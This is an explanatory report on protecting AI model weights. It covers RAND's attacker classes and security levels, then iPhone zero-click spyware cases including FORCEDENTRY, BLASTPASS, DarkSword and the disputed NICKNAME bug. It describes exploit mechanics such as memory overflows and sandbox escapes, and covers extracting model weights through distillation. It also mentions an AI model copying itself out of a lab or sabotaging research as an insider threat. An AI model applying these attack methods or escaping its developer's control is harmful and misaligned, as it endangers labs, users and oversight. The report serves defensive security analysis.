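# Security failures at AI labs and chip makers, and what they imply for protecting model weights

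## Model weights, who would steal them, and how their protection is rated

The weights of an AI model are the many numbers it learned in training. In a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the weights and the model's design (its architecture) together determine what text it produces in response to a prompt. Some developers publish their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, running the models on servers they control and sending customers only the answers. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights would no longer need the company to use the model. The security of AI labs, and of the chip makers and contractors they work with, therefore concerns governments as well as shareholders.

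### What a thief would get

Model weights are cheap to use compared with what they cost to produce. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues at the research organisation RAND, gave the field much of its vocabulary. It estimates that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. A thief who has the weights also needs computers to run them on and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

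A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each. Either would fit on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second can send one terabyte in a little over two hours. RAND put the leading models of 2024 in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. Their size is one of the few facts in the defender's favour, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than a stolen password. But an attacker without the bandwidth to send the weights may still be able to send the key that decrypts them.

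Once a copy of the weights is stolen, the developer cannot get it back. The model runs on the thief's machines, where the developer can neither watch for misuse nor switch it off. The stolen copy also lacks any filters that the developer runs on its own servers. The model's trained reluctance to help with certain requests is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes a thief stripping out the safeguards and passing the unrestricted model on at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger to that of models whose weights are public from the start, except that a stolen model may lack the precautions a developer takes before publishing.

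According to the same report, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the day leaked permanently. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The press reported both as leaks, not break-ins.

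### Four things an attacker can take

A headline about a hacked AI company can refer to any of four losses. One of them, the theft of weights described above, is permanent.

Unauthorised access to a running model is less serious than theft of its weights in one respect, because the developer can still see the queries and end the access by closing the account. Closing the account doesn't undo what the attacker has already done, though, and answers collected in bulk can be used to train another model, a technique called distillation. RAND includes distillation among the routes a weight thief might choose, because it can produce a rough working equivalent of the model without taking the weights. A more ambitious attacker might try to calculate the weights from the model's answers. Researchers have done this for one component, the embedding matrices, of several OpenAI models, using only the ordinary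 customer interface. The experts RAND asked about doing it for a whole model gave answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

Trade secrets are a third kind of loss: source code, training recipes, and the small discoveries that make one lab's models better than another's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains why these can be worth more than any single model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model that is usable at once, while a stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings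 of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made any language model they trained far more useful. Size doesn't protect such secrets, because some of the most valuable ideas in the field are short enough to be overheard in a phone call.

Staff and customer data contain no part of a model, but leaking them harms the people concerned and can help with a later attack. A blackmailer can use a home address to make threats, and an old password may still work on another account. In 2012, hackers reached the login details of Dropbox users with a password that a Dropbox employee had also used on LinkedIn, where an earlier breach had exposed it.

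### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

Whether a lab's weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists, and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system at each level can be expected to stop.

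| Level | Class of attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million |
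| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The rows differ in more than money. Attackers in the two highest classes can also draw on a state's legal protection, its taps on communication lines, and access that its intelligence service may have spent decades building. RAND estimated that the top countries can mount more than a hundred SL4 operations a year. SL5 operations are the few that such a country cares about most.

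The middle row groups disgruntled researchers with criminal gangs. A researcher has far less money and skill than a gang but already has a badge and a login. RAND put the two together because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND warned that they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab therefore begins to guard against its own staff when it moves from SL2 to SL3, a step the leading companies may not have completed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says that security reviews placed both labs at or just below SL3.

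RAND also set a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it judged to be the minimum in addition to those of the levels below. SL1 requires little more than basic security practices, while SL5 would require keeping the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the model is serving customers. In 2024 RAND thought that companies could not yet meet SL5, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

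### Thirty-eight ways in

The benchmarks are based on a catalogue of 38 attack routes in nine categories. RAND included a route if it found evidence that the route had been used, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them vouched for uses that were never made public. Most of the examples come from outside AI.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
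| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attackers used four previously unknown flaws to spy on the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | In 2022 a hacker got into Uber by deceiving its staff, and talked a way past its login-confirmation app |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
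| Bypassing the security system | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of internal data through an access token that opened more than it should have |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attackers exploited flaws in Ray, a tool that many AI companies use, to reach sensitive data and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | The security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach computers with no network connection |
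| Physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London |
| Supply chain | 3 | By compromising the software supplier SolarWinds, attackers reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who worked in US intelligence, through her opposition to American policy in Central America; she spied for well over a decade |

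The data exposed in the Microsoft case came to 38 terabytes, as much as 38 copies of the one-terabyte model worked out above, and nobody had to break into anything to reach it.

RAND's experts also scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each score is for a single attempt against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Success means getting one step closer to the weights, since a real operation usually combines several routes. The experts judged that eight of the 38 routes were probably beyond the three lower classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals can leave whole routes unguarded without noticing.

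A **zero-day** is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. A 2017 RAND study found that a typical one stayed hidden from outsiders for five years after its discovery. States differ from other attackers in having more zero-days. Layered defences that hold against an attacker with two may fail against one with fifty.

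A **credential** is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, a login token or a key. Someone who steals an employee's credential can log in as that employee. Many credentials are left exposed, and by one count, 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers upload to the code-sharing site GitHub contain one. **Multi-factor login** requires a second proof besides the password, often a code from a phone app or a small physical key. Attackers can trick people into revealing codes, and criminals have rented out a service that does this for $400 a month, but physical keys are much harder to phish.

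In **lateral movement**, an intruder who has got into one machine looks for further credentials and uses them to reach more important systems. RAND's closest heading is the expansion of illegitimate access. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, is an example. The attackers began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The flaw was not a zero-day, since a fix had existed for more than two years. They installed a program that recorded keystrokes, waited for the employee to type a work password, and used it to open sensitive company material.

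An **insider** is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. Recruiting one is easier than most people assume, because a spy can pose as someone who shares the target's views. A spy might claim to want to slow AI down when approaching an engineer who thinks it is advancing too fast, or pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching one who dislikes corporate secrecy. The experts disagreed about a good deal, but they came to agree that insiders were a concern.

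### What the levels measure

A security level is a judgement about which attackers a system would probably stop. RAND meant its benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them, and called them neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two competent reviewers could rate the same company differently by a level, or part of one. The definitions are also hedged. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop "most" of the relevant operations, and the SL5 definition is weaker still, describing only what one could plausibly claim.

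The 2024 levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They leave out sabotage of a model, misuse by paying customers, and the theft of code or training data, so a lab could do well on the scale and still lose its customers' records. RAND also left it to others to decide how much protection a given model should have. Because the routes of attack are largely independent, strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. Excellent encryption, for example, is of little use if a researcher has left a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

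The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a lab must limit authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Outsiders cannot see the evidence behind these disagreements. Many of the national security specialists said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Lists of known incidents therefore overrepresent clumsy attackers, which is a reason to treat the upper ratings as less certain than the lower ones.

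RAND reissued the report in June 2024 with minor corrections and an addition to its catalogue of attacks. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to trade secrets. They kept the five attacker classes, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also cites in its work on open-weight models. They split the ratings into a weight security level (WSL) and an insight security level (ISL), so a company might aim for WSL4 but settle for ISL2. The new catalogue has 44 routes, six of them specific to trade secrets, including departing employees and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several of the routes as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because those routes depend on somebody's carelessness.

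*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of concrete requirements for level five, the top of the scale, written on behalf of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the labs. It is meant to let labs reach that level by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to. The draft covers more than RAND did in 2024, including research and software, the data going into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the answers coming out, which an attacker could use for distillation. It also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a form of insider threat, though it does not yet contain measures designed specifically for that case.

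## FORCEDENTRY: spyware that takes over a phone without a click

A zero-click exploit takes over a device without any action by its owner. FORCEDENTRY is one of the best documented. The Israeli company NSO Group used it in 2021 to put its Pegasus spyware on iPhones. The attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple account name. The phone processed some files sent through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, before showing anything on the screen, so even a careful owner had no suspicious link to avoid.

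No AI lab was a known victim of FORCEDENTRY. The victims researchers identified were activists. The NICKNAME finding of 2025 involved people at AI companies, but it concerned a different and disputed flaw. Still, lab staff carry the same phones as everyone else, and someone trying to steal model weights can get login codes and private messages from a hacked phone.

### How Citizen Lab caught it

In March 2021, Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital espionage, examined the phone of an anonymous Saudi activist and found the Pegasus spyware on it. When the researchers later re-examined a backup of the phone, they found 31 files that had arrived just before the infection, all with names ending in ".gif", the extension for looping animations. Twenty-seven were actually copies of one tiny Photoshop file that crashed part of the phone's message software, and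 the other four were PDFs.

*FORCEDENTRY* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2021) reports that Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September 2021, and that Apple released a fix for iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches six days later. NSO had probably been using the exploit since February. Citizen Lab had named it in August, in a study of nine Bahraini activists whose iPhones had been hacked with Pegasus. According to Security Affairs' *New zero-click exploit used to target Bahraini activists' iPhones with NSO spyware*, some of those infections involved FORCEDENTRY or an older iMessage exploit called KISMET. Crash records from another hacked phone had pointed to an exploit of this kind, and the Saudi activist's backup supplied the files.

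Two traces are strong evidence that NSO made the spyware. It tried to erase its entries from the phone's data-usage log but left some behind, a bug Citizen Lab had seen only in Pegasus. It also ran under a process name that had appeared in a Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist in July 2020. Citizen Lab had never published that name, so an imitator could not have copied it from a report. Citizen Lab did not name the customer who used the spyware on the Saudi activist or establish what that customer took.

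### A picture that worked as a computer

Citizen Lab gave a sample to Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days. Two of the team's researchers, Beer and Groß, then published the first detailed account of how a zero-click iMessage exploit from a real attack works.

FORCEDENTRY exploited an Apple feature that made GIFs in chats loop forever instead of playing once. To loop them, the phone made an altered copy of every incoming file whose name ended in ".gif". The function that did this decoded the image and drew it again, although it appeared to simply copy the file. The decoder worked out the format from the file's contents and ignored its name, so anyone could label a different kind of image ".gif" and have the phone open it. This made more than 20 formats, and probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code, reachable by text message.

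NSO chose PDF, and specifically JBIG2, an image format that PDFs can contain. JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s, when storage was scarce, and office scanners used it to compress black-and-white pages of text. It saves space by storing a letter shape such as "e" once and listing everywhere it appears on the page. Because scanned copies of the same letter differ slightly, the file can also record where the original differed from the stored shape. The software restores those pixels by applying the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR to single bits. The format fell out of common use, partly because badly made compressors swapped similar characters and changed the figures on invoices, but Apple's PDF software could still read it.

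The flaw was in how the software counted shapes. Before drawing a page, it added up the shapes the file referred to and reserved memory for that many. It kept the total in a 32-bit counter, which goes up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from zero. A file that listed 4,294,967,306 shapes would leave the counter at 10. The software would reserve room for ten shapes and then start writing billions, overwriting whatever came next in memory.

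The overflow would normally have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed the software. NSO arranged the neighbouring memory so that the first few stray writes stopped the overflow and also replaced the picture's recorded height with a huge false one. Because of that false height, the software allowed drawing commands to read and change memory far outside the picture.

NSO still had to work out where in memory to write, because iPhones shuffle the locations of their software. An attacker who breaks into a web browser can run a short program to calculate the addresses, but an image format has no programming language. NSO made one out of the drawing operations. XOR with 1 flips a bit, so (a AND b) XOR 1 gives NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. NANDs alone are enough to build any digital circuit. A circuit that adds two bits, for instance, needs an XOR for the sum and an AND for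 the carry.

NSO used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer that had its own registers (slots for holding numbers) and could add and compare 64-bit numbers. When the phone decoded the picture, it ran the attackers' program, which searched memory, did arithmetic and prepared the next stage of the attack. Beer and Groß called this "pretty incredible, and at the same time, pretty terrifying".

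### Why Apple's filter did not stop it

Apple had already added a defense against iMessage attacks, called BlastDoor, in iOS 14. SecurityWeek (2021) describes it as a tightly sandboxed service for reading untrusted message data. A sandboxed process has very few permissions, so an attacker who takes it over with a malicious file still needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the phone. Citizen Lab suspects that BlastDoor put an end to KISMET and that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response.

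FORCEDENTRY bypassed BlastDoor because the GIF-looping step ran outside it. Early in the handling of each message, a separate helper process with looser restrictions copied GIFs to make them loop, and the fake GIFs exploited that process. NSO still had to escape the helper's own sandbox, but this was easier than escaping BlastDoor.

Apple's patch of 13 September fixed the counting error. A week later, iOS 15 moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor, and in October Apple reduced the range of formats the helper would accept on phones still running iOS 14. These two changes probably helped more than the patch, because they also closed the route to any undiscovered flaws in the other formats.

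### BLASTPASS, two years later

Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes a second NSO zero-click exploit, which worked on iPhones with the latest software. Researchers discovered it while checking the phone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation in Washington, and Apple issued a fix about a week later, on 7 September 2023.

*An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, March 2025) explains how the attack worked. This time the attackers sent a Wallet pass, the type of file that holds a boarding pass or a ticket. The images inside had names ending in ".png", but one was a WebP file and another was a TIFF. The WebP software built a decoding table from the file before checking whether the table was valid, so a malformed table could make it write one small number past the end of the reserved memory. The software then detected the error and stopped reading the image.

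That gave the attackers much less to work with than FORCEDENTRY had. Beer expected another computer made of image operations but said he was "completely wrong". The picture data took up about one kilobyte of a 5.5-megabyte file. Nearly everything else sat in a field meant for camera makers' notes and served only to arrange the phone's memory so that the stray number would be written where the attackers could use it. The TIFF then overwrote memory that the WebP had left exposed.

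NSO did not need a computer because it already knew the addresses. Each Wallet pass contained memory locations calculated in advance for that phone. Beer's working theory is that the attackers first used a separate flaw to leak this information, probably through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. He describes that part as mostly a mystery. Splitting the attack into two steps let NSO rely on well-known techniques, some of which it seems to have been using since 2022.

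Other researchers had guessed that the Wallet pass was a trick to get round BlastDoor, as the fake GIF had been. Beer found that the phone opened the images inside BlastDoor and that the attackers' code ran there too, although crash records from November 2023 later revealed a second path outside it. The code inside BlastDoor still needed a way out, and NSO hid that stage of the attack by encrypting it and sending the key in a later iMessage. Beer and Matthias Frielingsdorf of the phone-security company iVerify never recovered a message with the key, so they could not analyse the escape.

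In both attacks, NSO reached vulnerable software by giving a file the wrong extension. Beer concluded that sandboxes force an attacker to combine more flaws but do not necessarily reduce the amount of code a stranger can reach. He would make cutting that code a top priority. The same argument applies to servers that hold model weights, where every program that accepts outside data is a possible way in.

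### The market for phone spyware

NSO sells to governments, and a state with no skilled hackers of its own can buy a finished product. Beer and Groß call this "access-as-a-service". They ranked FORCEDENTRY among the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen, and judged that NSO's abilities now rivalled those previously thought to belong to only a handful of states. NSO had also shown that it could replace its tools as they stopped working, with a WhatsApp exploit in 2019, KISMET in 2020 and FORCEDENTRY in 2021.

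Their judgement means that a government can rent some of a leading state's hacking capability without building it. The judgement was about breaking into phones, though, and it does not put NSO in RAND's top class of attacker. Mercenary spyware attacks often cost millions of dollars, according to Apple guidance quoted in TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026). That is more than RAND assumes a criminal syndicate can spend on one operation, but within the budget it assumes for SL4 attackers.

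Investigators have linked Pegasus to the hacking of the *New York Times* journalist Ben Hubbard, human rights defenders in Morocco and Bahrain, and dozens of others, though NSO says that it serves governments responsibly. The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, which severely restricts American companies from doing business with it, and by the following summer Fortune (2022) described the firm as being in dire financial trouble. Marczak and colleagues argued that NSO's business model leads to its exposure, because customers who hack activists draw the attention of groups such as Citizen Lab. By the same logic, a customer who used the tool only on a few engineers would be more likely to keep it secret.

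In 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature against about 1,400 phones in two weeks. WhatsApp sued that October. *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (Space War, 2019) reports that WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists. WhatsApp won, and a jury awarded it $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, ruled that sum excessive but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025).

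The ban has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of breaking it by sending users malicious links and testing products on the service. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the accusation failed that October. WhatsApp relied on one investigator, who had found 23 accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO. It would not fully explain how he had found them because it feared helping spyware makers avoid detection, and Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not clear and convincing. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because it also did not want to expose security information.

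Paragon, a competitor of NSO also founded in Israel, sells a tool called Graphite. In June 2025 Citizen Lab reported that Graphite had infected the iPhones of two European journalists, again through iMessage and without a click. Apple had fixed the flaw that February.

### DarkSword: one tool, several users

An exploit can spread beyond its first users. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, March 2026) described DarkSword, an exploit combining six iPhone flaws that several unconnected attackers had been using since at least November 2025. It worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Unlike FORCEDENTRY, which needed no click, DarkSword required the target to open a web page, but the page could be an ordinary site that the attackers had hacked.

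| User | Where and when | How it reached targets | What its malware could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group Google has not identified | Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | A website imitating Snapchat | Messages, browser data, location history, microphone recordings |
| Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor | Turkey, November 2025; Malaysia, January 2026 | Websites set up for the attacks | Lists of accounts, photo thumbnails, the files of any installed app |
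| A suspected Russian espionage group | Ukraine, December 2025 to March 2026 | Hacked Ukrainian websites | Messages, stored passwords, photo data, cryptocurrency wallets |

Small mistakes suggest that these users got DarkSword from the same developer. The group in Saudi Arabia had a version that did not recognise iOS 18.7, which was two months old by then, so Google inferred that someone had written the code well before the group used it. A comment in the suspected Russian group's code suggested that the group did not know whether one of the settings was still needed.

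Apple had fixed all six flaws by the release of iOS 26.3. Three were zero-days when attackers used them, but by Google's account, attackers exploited the other three after Apple had released fixes. This suggests that the full attack worked only on phones that were behind on updates. Many phones were, and some still are. *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones* (Mendes, 2026) reported a new version that iVerify found in October. A month later, *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (AppleInsider, 2026) described a security report in which criminals accounted for most detections of iPhone spyware once reserved for governments. A lab that treats phone spyware as a problem for SL4 and above is therefore out of date, at least for staff who don't install updates.

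### Apple's defences in 2026

Apple has responded with two main protections. Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, switches off features that attackers often exploit. Owners must turn it on themselves and give up some convenience. Citizen Lab believed it would have blocked BLASTPASS. In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful attack by commercial spyware on a device with Lockdown Mode on. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, said his team had seen no evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026). The headline overstates the evidence, since an attack that could beat Lockdown Mode might also escape notice. Still, Apple and Amnesty both look for such attacks, and four years without a known failure is a good record.

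The other protection, Memory Integrity Enforcement, works without the owner doing anything. Apple announced it with the iPhone 17, according to *Apple Unveils iPhone Memory Protections to Combat Sophisticated Attacks* (Kovacs, 2025). It covers the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes. The hardware gives each block of memory a hidden tag and stops a program that tries to use a block with the wrong tag. FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS both depended on writing past the end of a block, the kind of error this check should catch. Older iPhones don't have the hardware for it.

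New flaws keep turning up. On 28 September 2026 Apple patched a zero-day in CoreGraphics, the image library that FORCEDENTRY had exploited five years earlier. *Apple Patches CoreGraphics Zero Day Exploited in Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026) says Apple had a report that someone might have used the flaw in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on particular people. Apple named neither the attackers nor the targets. The same month it fixed a zero-click flaw in iMessage, which researchers had apparently reported before any attacker found it.

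Apple also warns people it believes have been targeted with spyware. On 31 October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent such warnings to users in 110 countries, but did not confirm that any phone had been compromised. Thai politicians were among those alerted that autumn, and Levytam (2026), in *Apple Meets With Thai Officials Over iPhone Spyware Alerts [Report]*, reported that a Thai minister also distinguished between an alert and a confirmed compromise after meeting Apple. An alert is a good reason to have a phone examined, but it does not prove that the phone was compromised.

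Many companies could make more use of these protections. Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, told Muncaster that senior executives often get exemptions from their employers' device rules. He advised companies to list the people most at risk, turn on stronger protections for them and decide who may delay an update. He added that many companies' plans for responding to a break-in still cover laptops but not phones.

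## Suspected zero-click attacks on the phones of AI company staff

On 5 June 2025 the phone security company iVerify reported signs that someone had attacked iPhones in the United States and the European Union without the owners clicking on anything. The owners worked in politics, media, government and AI. Apple says iVerify found an ordinary bug. If iVerify is right, this is a rare public case of zero-click spyware aimed at people in the AI industry.

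### Six phones out of nearly 50,000

iVerify's software collects crash logs, the records an iPhone writes when a program fails. The company studied logs from nearly 50,000 devices, covering April 2024 to January 2025. Late in 2024 its software flagged some unusual crashes in imagent, the process that handles iMessage traffic. The researchers worked out which code had been running when each crash happened, and it always involved the feature that shares a contact's chosen name and photo. They called the flaw NICKNAME. In its announcement, iVerify (2025) counted six phones that it believed the same attacker had targeted, four with the crash signature and two with clear signs of a successful break-in.

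iVerify's technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, is more cautious. It describes suspicious file changes on only one phone and expresses "moderate confidence" that an attacker got into at least one phone.

It is also unclear how many of the six people worked in AI. The announcement refers to AI companies in the plural, while the technical report mentions only tech companies and their executives. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025) mentions a single AI company. iVerify has not named the people or their employers, so possibly only one of them worked in AI, and it is unknown whether that person's phone was among those with signs of a break-in.

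### The flaw in contact-name updates

iPhone owners can choose a name, photo and wallpaper for other people to see in Messages. When they change one, the recipient's phone downloads the new details from Apple's servers and passes them through BlastDoor, Apple's sandbox for untrusted messages. The imagent process then adds the update to a list and sends the list to other parts of the phone.

Before iOS 18.3, imagent sent out its working copy of the list. If another update arrived at the wrong moment, one task could change the list while a second task was still reading it. The second task might then try to use memory that the phone had already released, which programmers call a use-after-free error. Normally the program crashes, but an attacker who controls what goes into the released memory can sometimes make the phone run code. Apple fixed this by sending a copy of the list that can't be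 changed.

Apple agrees that the bug existed. iVerify theorizes that an attacker could have exploited it by sending many updates in quick succession, possibly without anything appearing on the screen. But iVerify never demonstrated an attack. In its tests, an update got through only if the sender and recipient had already been in contact, and the researchers could not say exactly what triggered the crash. An attacker would probably also have needed a second flaw to learn where things were in the phone's memory, as NSO apparently did for BLASTPASS. iVerify also said the crashes might be a side effect of an attack through some other flaw.

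### Rare crashes on important people's phones

iVerify's main argument is that the crashes were extremely rare and happened only to likely targets of espionage. The rarity proves little by itself. Two tasks have to collide within a tiny fraction of a second, so you would expect the crash to be rare even if nobody was attacking anyone. iVerify's own figures also disagree. A table in the technical report puts these crashes at 0.0016% of the crash files collected, the text beside it says less than 0.001%, and the announcement says 0.0001%. A phone can produce many files, so none of these is the share of phones affected. Six phones in 50,000 is about one in 8,000.

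The list of victims is more interesting, but its weight as evidence depends on what share of iVerify's customers were likely targets. If the crash strikes phones at random and one customer in ten is a likely target, the chance that all six victims would be likely targets is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. That chance rises to one in 64 if half of the customers are likely targets, and to about one in four if four in five are.

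iVerify did not publish that share. It said that the overwhelming majority of its users were ordinary consumers and employees, and that it had no reason to think the sample leaned too heavily towards people at high risk. Yet its co-founder Rocky Cole later gave a different impression of the people who used its phone checks in that period. According to Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, Cole said that two years earlier many of them had been elites with reasons to suspect spyware. The customer list also determined whom iVerify could find. NBC News' *High-profile Americans’ iPhones may have been targeted in hacking campaign* reported that the suspected victims included former members of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, which iVerify had worked for. Donald Trump's campaign had not hired iVerify, so there was no data from it to examine.

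"Likely target" is also a loose category, ranging here from campaign staff to technology executives. If iVerify chose it after seeing whose phones had crashed, the calculation above is too generous.

### What was left on the phones

A crash log records which process failed, when, and what code it was running. It does not preserve the message that caused the crash, so it cannot show who sent it or whether they meant any harm. When Beer analysed BLASTPASS, he had sample files from the attackers as well as logs of failed attempts, and he thought it almost impossible to work out the full method without the samples. iVerify had no such file, and by the time it obtained data from the phones, too much time had passed to recover other parts of an attack.

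Finding no spyware on the phones does not rule out an infection either. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's cyber-incident team, notes that phone spyware generally leaves few traces and does not stay on the device permanently.

The best trace came from one phone on which 18 folders for message attachments and chat data changed between 20 and 39 seconds after the crash and were later found empty. Attackers have cleaned up in a similar way in confirmed spyware cases, but iVerify acknowledged that an owner deleting messages in bulk could have caused the same changes. The company argued that the timing made this less plausible, because the deletions had happened exactly 20 seconds after a crash on two occasions, well outside business hours. But its own timeline shows this gap only once. It lists one imagent crash. The second burst of changes began 80 days later, and the only sign of a crash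 around then is a report submitted to Apple on day 81.

Another phone belonged to a senior European government official, who received a spyware warning from Apple about a month after the crash. Apple describes these warnings as high-confidence, according to SC Media's *Apple warns users of mercenary spyware attacks on iPhones* (2026), so someone probably targeted the official. But Apple does not tell recipients which spyware it detected, so the warning is not enough to connect the attempt to NICKNAME.

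### The suggested link to China

iVerify said that the circumstantial evidence "could indicate" the Chinese Communist Party but was not enough to identify the attacker. All the victims, it said, met at least one of three conditions: Chinese hackers had targeted them before, their business was against China's interests or of particular interest to it, or they had campaigned against the party. Some had been confirmed targets of Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign in which, according to the United States, China broke into AT&T, Verizon and other phone companies.

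Many prominent people in American politics and technology would meet those conditions, even if another country had attacked the phones or nobody had. *‘The world is in a mobile security crisis’* (Klepper, 2025), an Associated Press story, reported that the attackers left no clues to their identity. It also included the Chinese government's general denial of cyberespionage. NSO told NBC News that it was not involved.

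### Apple's denial and iVerify's interest

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, rejected the claim outright. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals*, he said that Apple's data from its devices pointed to "a conventional software bug" and that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence of an attack. Apple can see crash data from far more phones than iVerify can, but it gave only its conclusion, without the numbers. If the same crash had also occurred on the phones of people unlikely to interest spies, publishing those numbers would have settled much of the argument.

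Both companies have something to gain, since Apple sells phones partly on their reputation for security and iVerify sells protection against the kind of attack it reported. iVerify's sales paper *Beyond MDM* compares the phone-management software that many companies already use to a door lock, and argues that those companies also need an alarm system. NowSecure (2025) called the NICKNAME analysis credible and saw similarities to the crashes in earlier zero-click attacks, but NowSecure is also in the phone-security business. iVerify also cited a review by Patrick Wardle, an independent expert on Apple security. It said he supported the broad conclusion that attackers are compromising phones in the United States.

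On the public evidence, NICKNAME was a real bug, and an attack using it is possible but unproven. iVerify's case is strong enough to justify checking the phones of people with access to valuable models, but it does not confirm an attack on an AI company.

### Since June 2025

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a captured NICKNAME exploit, and neither side appears to have changed its position. There is also no publicly confirmed newer case of spyware on an AI employee's phone. The closest case is an attack on a developer of hacking tools, reported in TechCrunch's *Apple alerts exploit developer that his iPhone was targeted with government spyware*. Apple sent out a large round of warnings in autumn 2026, and the recipients who came forward included journalists (Smalley, 2026, *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*) and German members of parliament and officials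 (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries*).

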